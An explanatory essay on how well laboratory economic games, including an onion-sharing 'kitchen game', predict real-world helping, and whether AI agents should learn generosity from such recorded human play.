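The three requests for money are more informative when pooled. Among those 180 people, the correlation between dictator game giving and donations was −0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.20 to 0.09). Pooling adds some noise because people prefer different charities, but a strong connection between dictator game giving and giving when asked would probably have been visible.

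The games did predict each other. Of the 24 pairs of game decisions that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could compare, 16 were significantly correlated. For example, people who gave more as dictators tended to return more in one of the trust games (a correlation of 0.50). But participants made all these decisions about money on the same day and on the same computers, which may have encouraged them to follow one rule throughout.

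Behavior in the games was also slightly correlated with how much people said they had helped others in the past. Dictator giving had a correlation of 0.20 with the 20-item questionnaire, which is low but unlikely to be due to chance. One explanation is that a questionnaire averaging 20 kinds of helping over many years is a steadier measure than a single response to a stranger with a box. Another is that people who like to appear generous do so both on questionnaires and in games.

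### The average correlation

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also conducted a meta-analysis of earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour in that meta-analysis was 0.14, and that 39.7 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. The square of 0.14 is 0.0196, so about 2 per cent of the variation between people in real helping goes with how they played, and the other 98 per cent is unrelated to it.

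Suppose a researcher predicts that everyone in the top half on the game will also be in the top half for helping outside it, and likewise for the bottom half. If both measures follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.14, about 54 per cent of these predictions would be right, compared with 50 per cent from tossing a coin.

About 40 per cent of the results were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, which suggests that some games do predict some behaviours. However, the true average could be lower than 0.14, because researchers are more likely to write up and publish a correlation than the lack of one. The meta-analysis included unpublished studies, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a researcher who finds nothing may never write a paper.

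### How much of the weakness is noise

The average could also be too low, because unreliable scores weaken correlations. Researchers who can estimate the reliability of both measures can reverse this effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of game × reliability of field measure)

If the reliability is 0.6 for the game and 0.4 for the field measure, an observed correlation of 0.14 becomes:

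0.14 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.14 ÷ 0.49 = 0.29

The shared variance rises from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent. With these reliabilities, even two measures of the same thing would have an observed correlation of only 0.49, so it would be unfair to compare 0.14 with 1.

The answer depends heavily on the reliabilities, which here are only examples:

| Reliability of game | Reliability of field measure | 0.14 after correction |
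|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.49 |

Helping is usually harder to measure reliably in the field than in the game. Someone may refuse to carry a box because they are late for a train, and agree the next day. To estimate how reliably a request measures helping, researchers would have to repeat it with the same people, but in the LSE study each person faced only one request.

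Noise can't easily explain the LSE results on donations, because dividing even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.09, by 0.49 gives only 0.18. Correcting for noise also doesn't make the game more useful for judging a particular person. If a researcher has one noisy score for each player, the correlation available for prediction is still 0.14, whatever it would be with perfect measures.

There may also be no single tendency to help for a game to measure. Wang and Navarro-Martinez observed 366 people in two real situations, one a request for a charity donation and the other an email about volunteering. The correlation between the two behaviours was 0.02. Suppose that one general trait, altruism, affects both equally and nothing else connects them. The trait's correlation with each behaviour would then be √0.02, or 0.14. Even a perfect test of altruism would predict either behaviour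 no better than the average game does. (The match with the meta-analysis is a coincidence, and with 366 people the true correlation between the behaviours could be as high as 0.12, which would raise the trait's correlation with each to 0.35.)

Adding up many behaviours would help. If people had ten chances to help, and helping on any one had a correlation of 0.02 with helping on any other, the same perfect test would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the total. The reasons that affect a single occasion, such as the train, partly cancel out, while the small influence of altruism adds up. Wang and Navarro-Martinez cite their own work in which abstract games predict combined measures of real behaviour fairly well but individual acts poorly. A game may therefore predict how much someone helps over a year better than whether they help on a particular occasion.

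### Making the game resemble the real situation

A researcher who cares about a particular behaviour can instead build the game around it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried this in three experiments with 440 participants in total. They began with an ordinary dictator game and, step by step, made it more like a charity collection.

A few days after playing, participants came back to the laboratory for unrelated tasks and received €15 in notes and coins. As they left through a university square, an assistant with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity. A few weeks later, they received an email with a link to volunteering opportunities, and the researchers recorded what they clicked on.

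| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Divide €5 with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earn €5 by typing, then divide it with a charity | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earn €4.90 by typing, then meet a collector at the laboratory door | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The plain dictator game explained about 4 per cent of the variation in donations, roughly as much as a questionnaire on five broad personality traits did. The last version explained about 43 per cent. Two of the experiments included a comparison group who hadn't played the game. This group donated about as much in the square as the people who had played, so playing doesn't seem to have changed what people gave.

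Most of the rise in the correlation came when participants had to earn the money. When the experimenter provided it, only 15 per cent gave the charity nothing. When participants earned it, 47 per cent gave nothing, much closer to the roughly half who did so in the square. Meeting the collector in person raised the correlation by only another 0.07, which could easily be chance. Different people took part in each experiment, so the comparison between the second and third versions isn't perfect, but a rise of 0.40 is too large for that to explain.

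This is encouraging for helping games, because players earn their points, but it may be a mistake to expect a correlation of 0.65. In the last version, somebody with a bucket asks for money for a charity, and a few days later somebody with a bucket does the same for a similar charity. A person who never gives to collectors will refuse both times. The game predicts that refusal very well, but it shows almost nothing about whether the same person would volunteer.

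The misdirected letter is a less obvious match. People receive a letter meant for someone else and can pass it on or ignore it. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner used this method in 2013 with students in Cologne and Bern who had played a dictator game. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list the connection Franzen and Pointner found as real but weak. Passing on a letter takes effort rather than money, so in that respect it resembles leaving an onion on the bridge more than dropping coins in a bucket does.

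To match a game to a real situation, researchers must decide which situation the game is about. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers that used these games in leading journals and found that 34 named a real setting to which the results should apply. For the dictator game, the settings included charity, health care, taxation and military action. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla then used a language model to read 433 more papers and surveyed 89 experimental and behavioural economists. All three sources produced broadly similar lists of settings.

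The list records what economists expect, which may be wrong. Its main use is to keep researchers from making excuses once they see the results. A researcher could say the kitchen game was never about blood if onion sharing failed to predict blood donation, but point out that both involve giving up something of one's own to a stranger if it succeeded. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla warn that this freedom encourages selective reporting. Researchers lose that freedom when they name the real behaviour before collecting data.

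### Telling groups apart

A game that is poor at predicting individuals may still distinguish groups, whose averages are less noisy.

One way to test this is to study people already known to help. In a study that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Myers had 205 volunteer firefighters in Vermont and 189 other residents play dictator games. Giving in the game was related to being a volunteer firefighter. Among the firefighters, it was also related to the hours of training they reported, but not to the hours they reported spending on calls or to their recorded responses to calls.

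Shawn Rhoads and colleagues (2023) studied people who had made much larger sacrifices, including some who had donated a kidney to a stranger. Most people will give up less money for those they are less close to, but this decline was less steep in the altruists than in ordinary participants. This difference suggests that laboratory choices have some connection with major sacrifices outside the laboratory. The sacrifice itself may also have caused part of the difference, since someone who has donated a kidney has good reason to think of themselves as generous and to choose accordingly.

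The task would still be a poor way to find future donors, because donation is so rare. Suppose that one person in 100,000 donates a kidney to a stranger, and that all of these donors would score in the top tenth on some game. Only one in 10,000 high scorers would then be a donor. Predicting that a particular high scorer will donate would almost always be wrong, even if donors and non-donors had very different scores on average.

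Groups not selected for helpfulness provide a harder test. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia and found that the number of members who cooperate when others do was related to the groups' forest management. But a study of 453 villagers in Sierra Leone found no connection between behavior in a public goods game and contributions to a village project, and a study of 413 villagers in India found none between behavior in a similar game and how people shared out salt. These two studies compared individuals, so they don't contradict the Ethiopian result. Three studies are too few to show when averages can be trusted.

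For the kitchen game, even a real difference between the groups could be hard to find elsewhere. Latino participants outscored White participants by about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose the onion score has a reliability of 0.6 and is as weakly related to real helping as the average game. If the groups differ in nothing else that affects helping, the expected difference outside the game is:

0.4 × 0.14 ÷ 0.6 = 0.09 standard deviations

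The calculation divides by 0.6 because averaging removes most of the noise from the groups' scores. A study would need about 3,600 people, half from each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. The groups may also differ in other ways that affect real helping, and these could make the difference in real helping larger or smaller, or the reverse of the one in the kitchen.

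### How much people give

Some researchers have measured generosity outside the laboratory without comparing how the same people behave in two settings. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a dictator game in Las Vegas in 2013. People at bus stops unexpectedly received casino chips, which they could share with a stranger nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any chips.

This fits Levitt and List's warning about scrutiny, and it suggests that the usual figure of about a quarter of the money depends on people knowing they are in a study. But most participants leaving the LSE laboratory carried the boxes even though they also thought their experiment had finished, so the result doesn't show that people are selfish whenever they think no researcher is watching. An assistant had asked those participants for help in person, while the stranger at the bus stop had no obvious need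 of casino chips. The second cook in the kitchen game is somewhere in between, with a visible problem and an exclamation mark to draw attention to it.

Ryan Dwyer and colleagues (2023) studied 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including almost $1,700 on donations to charity. The researchers asked half the recipients to share their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private, and the two groups were about equally generous.

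People can therefore be generous with large sums, which goes against a simple version of the prediction that people act less morally as more money is at stake. But "other people" includes friends and family, whereas people in a dictator game give to strangers. The donations to charity, about 17 per cent of the total, are a closer comparison. The participants also knew they were in a study and had not earned the money.

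Neither study shows whether a game can identify the more generous people. A game could rank people perfectly by generosity and still be wrong about how much each person gives. If everyone gave a quarter of their money in the laboratory and nothing at the bus stop, the game would badly overestimate giving, but we couldn't calculate a correlation between giving in the two settings because everyone would behave the same way in each.

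### Effects of changing the game

Researchers also use games to find out what makes people help more. In the kitchen game, sharing roughly doubled among players whose partner had shared with them. Receiving help could have the same effect outside the game even if people who are generous in the game are not especially generous elsewhere, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose Ben gives three onions a round and helps a colleague once a month, while Carla gives one onion and helps three times a month. The game ranks them in the wrong order. But if receiving help leads each of them to give one more onion and to help once more a month, the game still correctly shows that receiving help increases helping. A game might also rank people well, while the increase after receiving help appears only when the favour is fresh and the next chance to help comes a minute later. The library workers who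 received an unexpected pay rise worked harder for only 90 minutes.

To test such an effect, researchers would randomly decide who receives help in the game and, separately, in a real setting, then compare the two increases. The LSE study and the charity experiments did not do this, so their correlations are not evidence for or against it. Current evidence best supports using a game to predict a specific behaviour that it closely resembles. It gives some support for using games to distinguish groups of unusually helpful people, and very little for using an abstract game to predict whether a particular person will help on a particular occasion.

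### Testing a helping game

The studies of the kitchen game, the Farm Task and the rescue game did not compare players' behaviour with helping outside the game. None of the 27 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list used a spatial helping game, in which players move around and have to notice when someone needs help. They mostly used dictator, trust and public goods games.

A spatial game might predict helping elsewhere better than these do, because it includes earned points, effort and a visible need. But it might do worse, because differences in skill and attention add noise. For example, someone who readily holds doors for people may share few onions in the game because they are slow with a keyboard.

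Researchers could first choose one kind of real helping to predict, such as giving a few minutes to a stranger who asks. They would then need a request that some people accept and others refuse. Carrying boxes to the basement was too easy, with 88 per cent agreeing, so they could pilot longer or heavier jobs until about half of people agree. For participants recruited online, the request could come a week after the game, from a seemingly unrelated researcher who needs a few minutes of unpaid help testing some instructions. Recording how many minutes each person gives would provide more information than a yes or no.

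A single request would be too noisy a measure, so the researchers would do better to make three or four over several weeks and add up the results. They would need about 400 people who complete everything for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14. They should also include people who never play the game, in case sharing onions makes players feel they have already done their good deed or prompts them to do another.

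All the participants could also play an ordinary dictator game and a round in the kitchen without a neighbour, to measure how quickly they cook. If onion sharing predicted real helping no better than the dictator game did, there would be little reason to build a kitchen to predict it. If onion sharing predicted better, but its advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for cooking speed, the game would mostly be measuring how quick and attentive people are. Quick, attentive people may be more useful to a stranger without caring more about the stranger than others do.

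## Decide whether the measured generosity is a value to copy

Suppose the kitchen game measured generosity perfectly, and players who shared more onions also helped more in the rest of their lives. A designer would still have to decide whether an AI should behave as the players do, because measuring how people behave doesn't show how an AI ought to treat them.

### The case for learning from behaviour

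If a company decides how generous its AI should be, users everywhere get that company's view of what people owe each other. Oliveira and colleagues point out that people, including those who build AI, find it hard to appreciate the values of other cultures. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that developers shouldn't hard-code one universal set of values.

Asking each community to write down its values would only partly solve this. Few people could say how long a detour they would make for a stranger, although they regularly make such decisions. Andrew Meltzoff says that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught'".

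Behavior in games does seem to reflect some of these unwritten habits. Henrich and colleagues, in *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies and found large differences between them. People were more generous and cooperative in societies where they gained more from cooperating in daily life and where markets played a larger part. In many cases, people played much as they usually dealt with each other.

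An agent that keeps learning from a community can also adapt as customs change, without anyone having to rewrite a rule. But the agent influences the community too. Players in the kitchen game roughly doubled their sharing after a bot had shared with them. If many agents shared at today's average rate, some of the behaviour they learned from next year would be a response to their own sharing.

### What people do and what they endorse

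A player in the kitchen game has 60 seconds to fill a pot, with a score on the screen, and may act in ways they would not defend afterwards. Similarly, many motorists drive at 35 miles an hour where the limit is 30 but would still want a self-driving car to keep to the limit, and an agent that copied the average motorist would learn to break it.

The comparison with children supports copying the players' generosity less than it first appears to. Meltzoff also says that parents act the way they want their children to act, so they choose what to demonstrate. The kitchen players were trying to make soup, and Oliveira and colleagues do not report asking them to set an example.

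Treiman and colleagues told people that their choices would train an AI, and those people rejected unfair offers more often, even though doing so meant giving up money. The researchers treat this as a bias, which it is if the aim is to describe how people normally behave. But these choices may be better training data for building an AI that people would approve of.

A designer could instead collect people's judgements about what is right. In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was about to kill someone and chose whom it should spare. Such questions can cover situations that people would never want to act out.

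Judgements have faults too. The visitors gave up nothing by answering, and FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people who imagine a sacrifice can be much more generous than people who make one. The researchers also choose the options, so a visitor who thinks the car should have slowed down earlier has no way to say so. And a judgement can be made without reflection, since someone can click through a dozen dilemmas as hastily as they can cook a soup.

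Researchers could combine the two sources by showing players a recording of the first round with the other cook's longer walk marked, asking how an AI cook should have played, and then letting them replay the round for real points. Suppose Dana gives away one of her ten onions in the first round, says an AI should give four, and gives two in the replay. An agent meant to predict Dana should learn from her first choice. An agent that uses Dana's own resources should probably follow her replay choice, because she made it after thinking about it and still had to give up the onions. She gave up nothing by saying four, but that answer is useful evidence about how she wants machines to treat people.

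### The self-interest in the recordings

In the donation task, the agents valued their own resource at 1 and the other agent's at only 0.08 (the White agent) or 0.27 (the Latino agent). If the rewards for helping several others added up, the White agent would value its own money more than that of 12 others combined, and the Latino agent would value its own more than that of three others combined.

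People need to eat and pay rent, so they have good reasons to put themselves first. A software agent may not have such needs. Some of the self-interest in the recordings also came from the researchers' instruction to deliver as many soups as possible. Oliveira and colleagues say the high value both groups placed on onions in their own pot reflects this goal. An agent trained on the recordings therefore learns to put itself first partly because the players were told to deliver soups.

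The obvious fix is to delete the agent's reward for having money, along with the penalty for running out. The only reward left would be:

*w* × (1 if the other agent has money, 0 if not)

With this reward, it no longer matters whether *w* is 0.08 or 0.27, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Both agents would try to keep the other one supplied for as long as possible. The difference between the two groups would disappear, because the game measured how people trade their own interests against someone else's. An agent with no self-interest can learn from the recordings only that helping is good.

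Most agents will still need something on the other side of the trade, and what it should be depends on the job:

- An assistant that manages a user's money has to weigh that user's interests. But even a user who gives freely may not want software to give on their behalf without asking.
- A delivery robot has to keep enough charge to finish its round. It needs the charge only for its work, so it has no reason to hoard any once the round is over.
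- A program that allocates food parcels has nothing of its own to give up. It has to divide the parcels between families, and the onion recordings don't help with that because they have only one recipient.

### How the name of a game changes generosity

People's generosity also depends on what they think the game is about. For *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) ran 50 trust games with Maasai men in Kenya. Both players started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage, and Cronk tripled whatever the first player gave. In half the games, the instructions added one sentence, "This is an osotua game."

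Osotua, literally "umbilical cord", is a Maasai relationship of gift-giving. It usually begins when someone asks for help. A partner should ask only for what they need, and the other should give that much, but no more, if they can. Neither has to repay the other, and one may do all the giving for years.

Players who heard the extra sentence gave an average of 28 per cent of what they had, and those who didn't gave 35 per cent. First players who heard it also expected less back, 64 shillings instead of 90. The evidence for a drop in giving is fairly weak. Cronk tested only for a decrease, and a test for a change in either direction would give a P value of just under 0.05. The drop among first players alone was not statistically significant.

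Cronk argues that the word "osotua" made the men think about need instead of investment. Without it, first players who gave more expected a larger share in return, as investors would. With it, second players returned a larger share to those who had given less, perhaps because they took a small gift as a sign of need. A designer who scored generosity by the amount given would instead conclude that the word made the men less generous.

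The two versions of the game measure different things, so neither should be treated as the true measure of Maasai generosity. The plain game is better evidence of how these men treat an unknown person when cash is involved, and the osotua game is better evidence of how they think partners should treat each other. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) also found that how much Maasai participants shared depended on what they were sharing and how close they were to the other person. An agent meant to learn from them would need to know about the relationship and the need, which a single rate of giving leaves out.

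A game's name can have a large effect even when it doesn't refer to a local custom. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". In Matthew O'Brien's account in *The Atlantic*, 67 per cent cooperated in the first and 33 per cent in the second. People asked to predict the results greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate. An agent trained on the Community Game would seem to have learned from much kinder people than one trained on the Wall Street Game.

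The names may have changed what players expected of each other rather than how much they cared. Someone willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner has more reason to do so when the game sounds friendly. A dictator doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, and *Do people care about social context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) found no effect of such framing in three large dictator game experiments. In another game, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite of the student result, with higher contributions under the "Wall Street" name. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs about each other.

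Wording can still affect dictators if it changes whose money they think they are dividing. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* compared standard sets of instructions for the dictator game in a classroom experiment. Students gave the other person an average of 52 per cent of the money when the instructions made the task seem like dividing money, and 35 per cent when the instructions made it seem like generosity.

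Researchers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the name, because players will supply their own. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, described an unnamed public goods game to 193 Americans and asked how much of 100 units they would contribute. The 61 per cent who said the game resembled teamwork offered 56 units on average, and the others offered 45. A separate sample, given a named game, offered 57 units in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game". The choices in both studies were hypothetical, and people in the first may have said "teamwork" to justify an offer they had already made. Eriksson and Strimling then ran a version with real money in which some people said what the game resembled before making their offer, and they conclude that players' own associations can matter about as much as a name does.

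This is a particular risk in comparisons between cultures. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which calling a game a "community experiment" raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany, probably because the German word for community, *Gemeinschaft*, has good associations in Switzerland and bad ones in Germany. A researcher who used the word in both countries could mistake its different associations for a difference in generosity.

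The same could be true of the kitchen game. If more Latino participants saw the two cooks as a team and more White participants saw them as rivals, the groups could have shared different numbers of onions while caring equally about the other cook. That might also count as a cultural difference, but it would be a poor guide to how either group behaves when everyone sees the situation as teamwork.

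To find out, researchers could run the game under several descriptions and ask players what it reminded them of. If Latino participants shared more under every description, the difference would be more likely to reflect a value. If they shared more under only one, the agent would need to distinguish that kind of situation from others. In either case, the most useful description for training is the one closest to the agent's intended job, provided that players still endorse their choices when they review them.

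### Applying a group average to individuals

A group's average may fit few of its members, and the two groups in the kitchen game overlapped heavily. Rao suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. This is easiest to imagine where most people share a culture. In the United States, Latino and White people often use the same apps and live in the same towns, so a company would have to ask for each user's ethnicity, or guess it, to give them the matching agent.

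Suppose a bank did this with an assistant that makes small donations from customers' accounts. The Latino agent gave more in the donation task, so the bank would give away more of Latino customers' money than of White customers' money, based on how many onions other people shared in a game. A Latino customer who prefers to save would lose money, and a generous White customer would find that the assistant gives too little.

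The bank could do better by looking at what each customer does. Group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in onion sharing. If a player's sharing in two rounds had a correlation of 0.45, as giving in the dictator game does over two years, one round would account for about 20 per cent of the variation in the other. Asking customers how much they want to give would be even simpler.

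Oliveira and colleagues recognise the related danger that an AI could learn stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination from the people it observes, as children do. They reply that developers can still add filters, some to monitor what the AI learns from and others to monitor what it does and stop anything discriminatory, illegal or against the principles of the society it works in. They also argue that a reward function with readable features, such as "other agent has onion", lets people regularly check what the AI has learned to value.

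Filters should work well against acts that are plainly wrong in themselves, such as refusing to help someone because of their race. They would be less likely to catch the bank's assistant, because no single donation is objectionable and the pattern appears only when someone compares customers. A person inspecting the reward functions could see the 0.08 and the 0.27, but would need another standard to decide whether the gap was acceptable.

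That standard can't come from the recordings. The researchers rely on law and social principles, so they accept that an AI needs some values it doesn't learn by watching people. This is compatible with their approach, since stated rules could set the limits and observed behaviour could guide the AI within them. But somebody has to write the rules, and people from different cultures may disagree about them.

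The researchers also worry that someone could win a person's trust with an AI that mimics their cultural identity, a risk that filters on discrimination would not address. Someone using AI could do this to far more people than a human impostor could.

### When generosity isn't enough

A hypothetical robot helps the residents of a block of flats and has promised to bring Mr Osei his medicine at noon. At ten to twelve, Rosa is struggling upstairs with her shopping, and Jim has dropped his walking stick on another floor. Helping each of them would take six minutes, so the robot can't help both and still be on time. When it approaches Rosa, she says she would rather manage by herself.

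Giving the robot an altruism weight of *w* doesn't settle whether it should go to Rosa or Jim, because *w* multiplies both their benefits equally. However willing the robot is to make sacrifices, it still needs a way to compare their needs.

The promise to Mr Osei is a different problem, because he is the one who has to wait if the robot is late. Suppose the programmer counts his wait as a cost of 10 to the robot, and the benefit of staying to help a second person is 30. A robot that gives that benefit a weight of 0.2 would leave on time, since 0.2 × 30 is 6, which is less than 10. A robot with a weight of 0.5 would stay, since 0.5 × 30 is 15. The more altruistic robot would be more likely to break its promise, even though it would be giving up Mr Osei's time and not its own.

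Rosa's refusal shows that a benefit can depend on what the other person wants. She may be practising the stairs after an operation, or she may just like to do things for herself. If the programmer measures benefit by how quickly Rosa gets upstairs, the robot will try to take her bags, and a higher weight will make it try harder. The osotua rule of answering a request with no more than the person needs would work better here than a high onion score.

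A richer game could include parts of all three problems:

| Problem | What a game could add | What calls for another source |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in need | A third kitchen, with time to help only one neighbour | Considered judgements about whose need should come first, including from people who depend on help |
| A duty to someone else | A soup already promised to a customer | Laws, contracts and professional rules about what the agent owes |
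| Unwanted help | A button to decline onions, and a cook who earns more by using their own | The person's own answer when the agent asks |

The game would show what players do in these situations, such as whether they keep offering onions after the other cook declines. It would be least informative about duties, because players may see little harm in disappointing an imaginary customer. The researchers could make the promise matter by tying a real participant's pay to the soup arriving on time.
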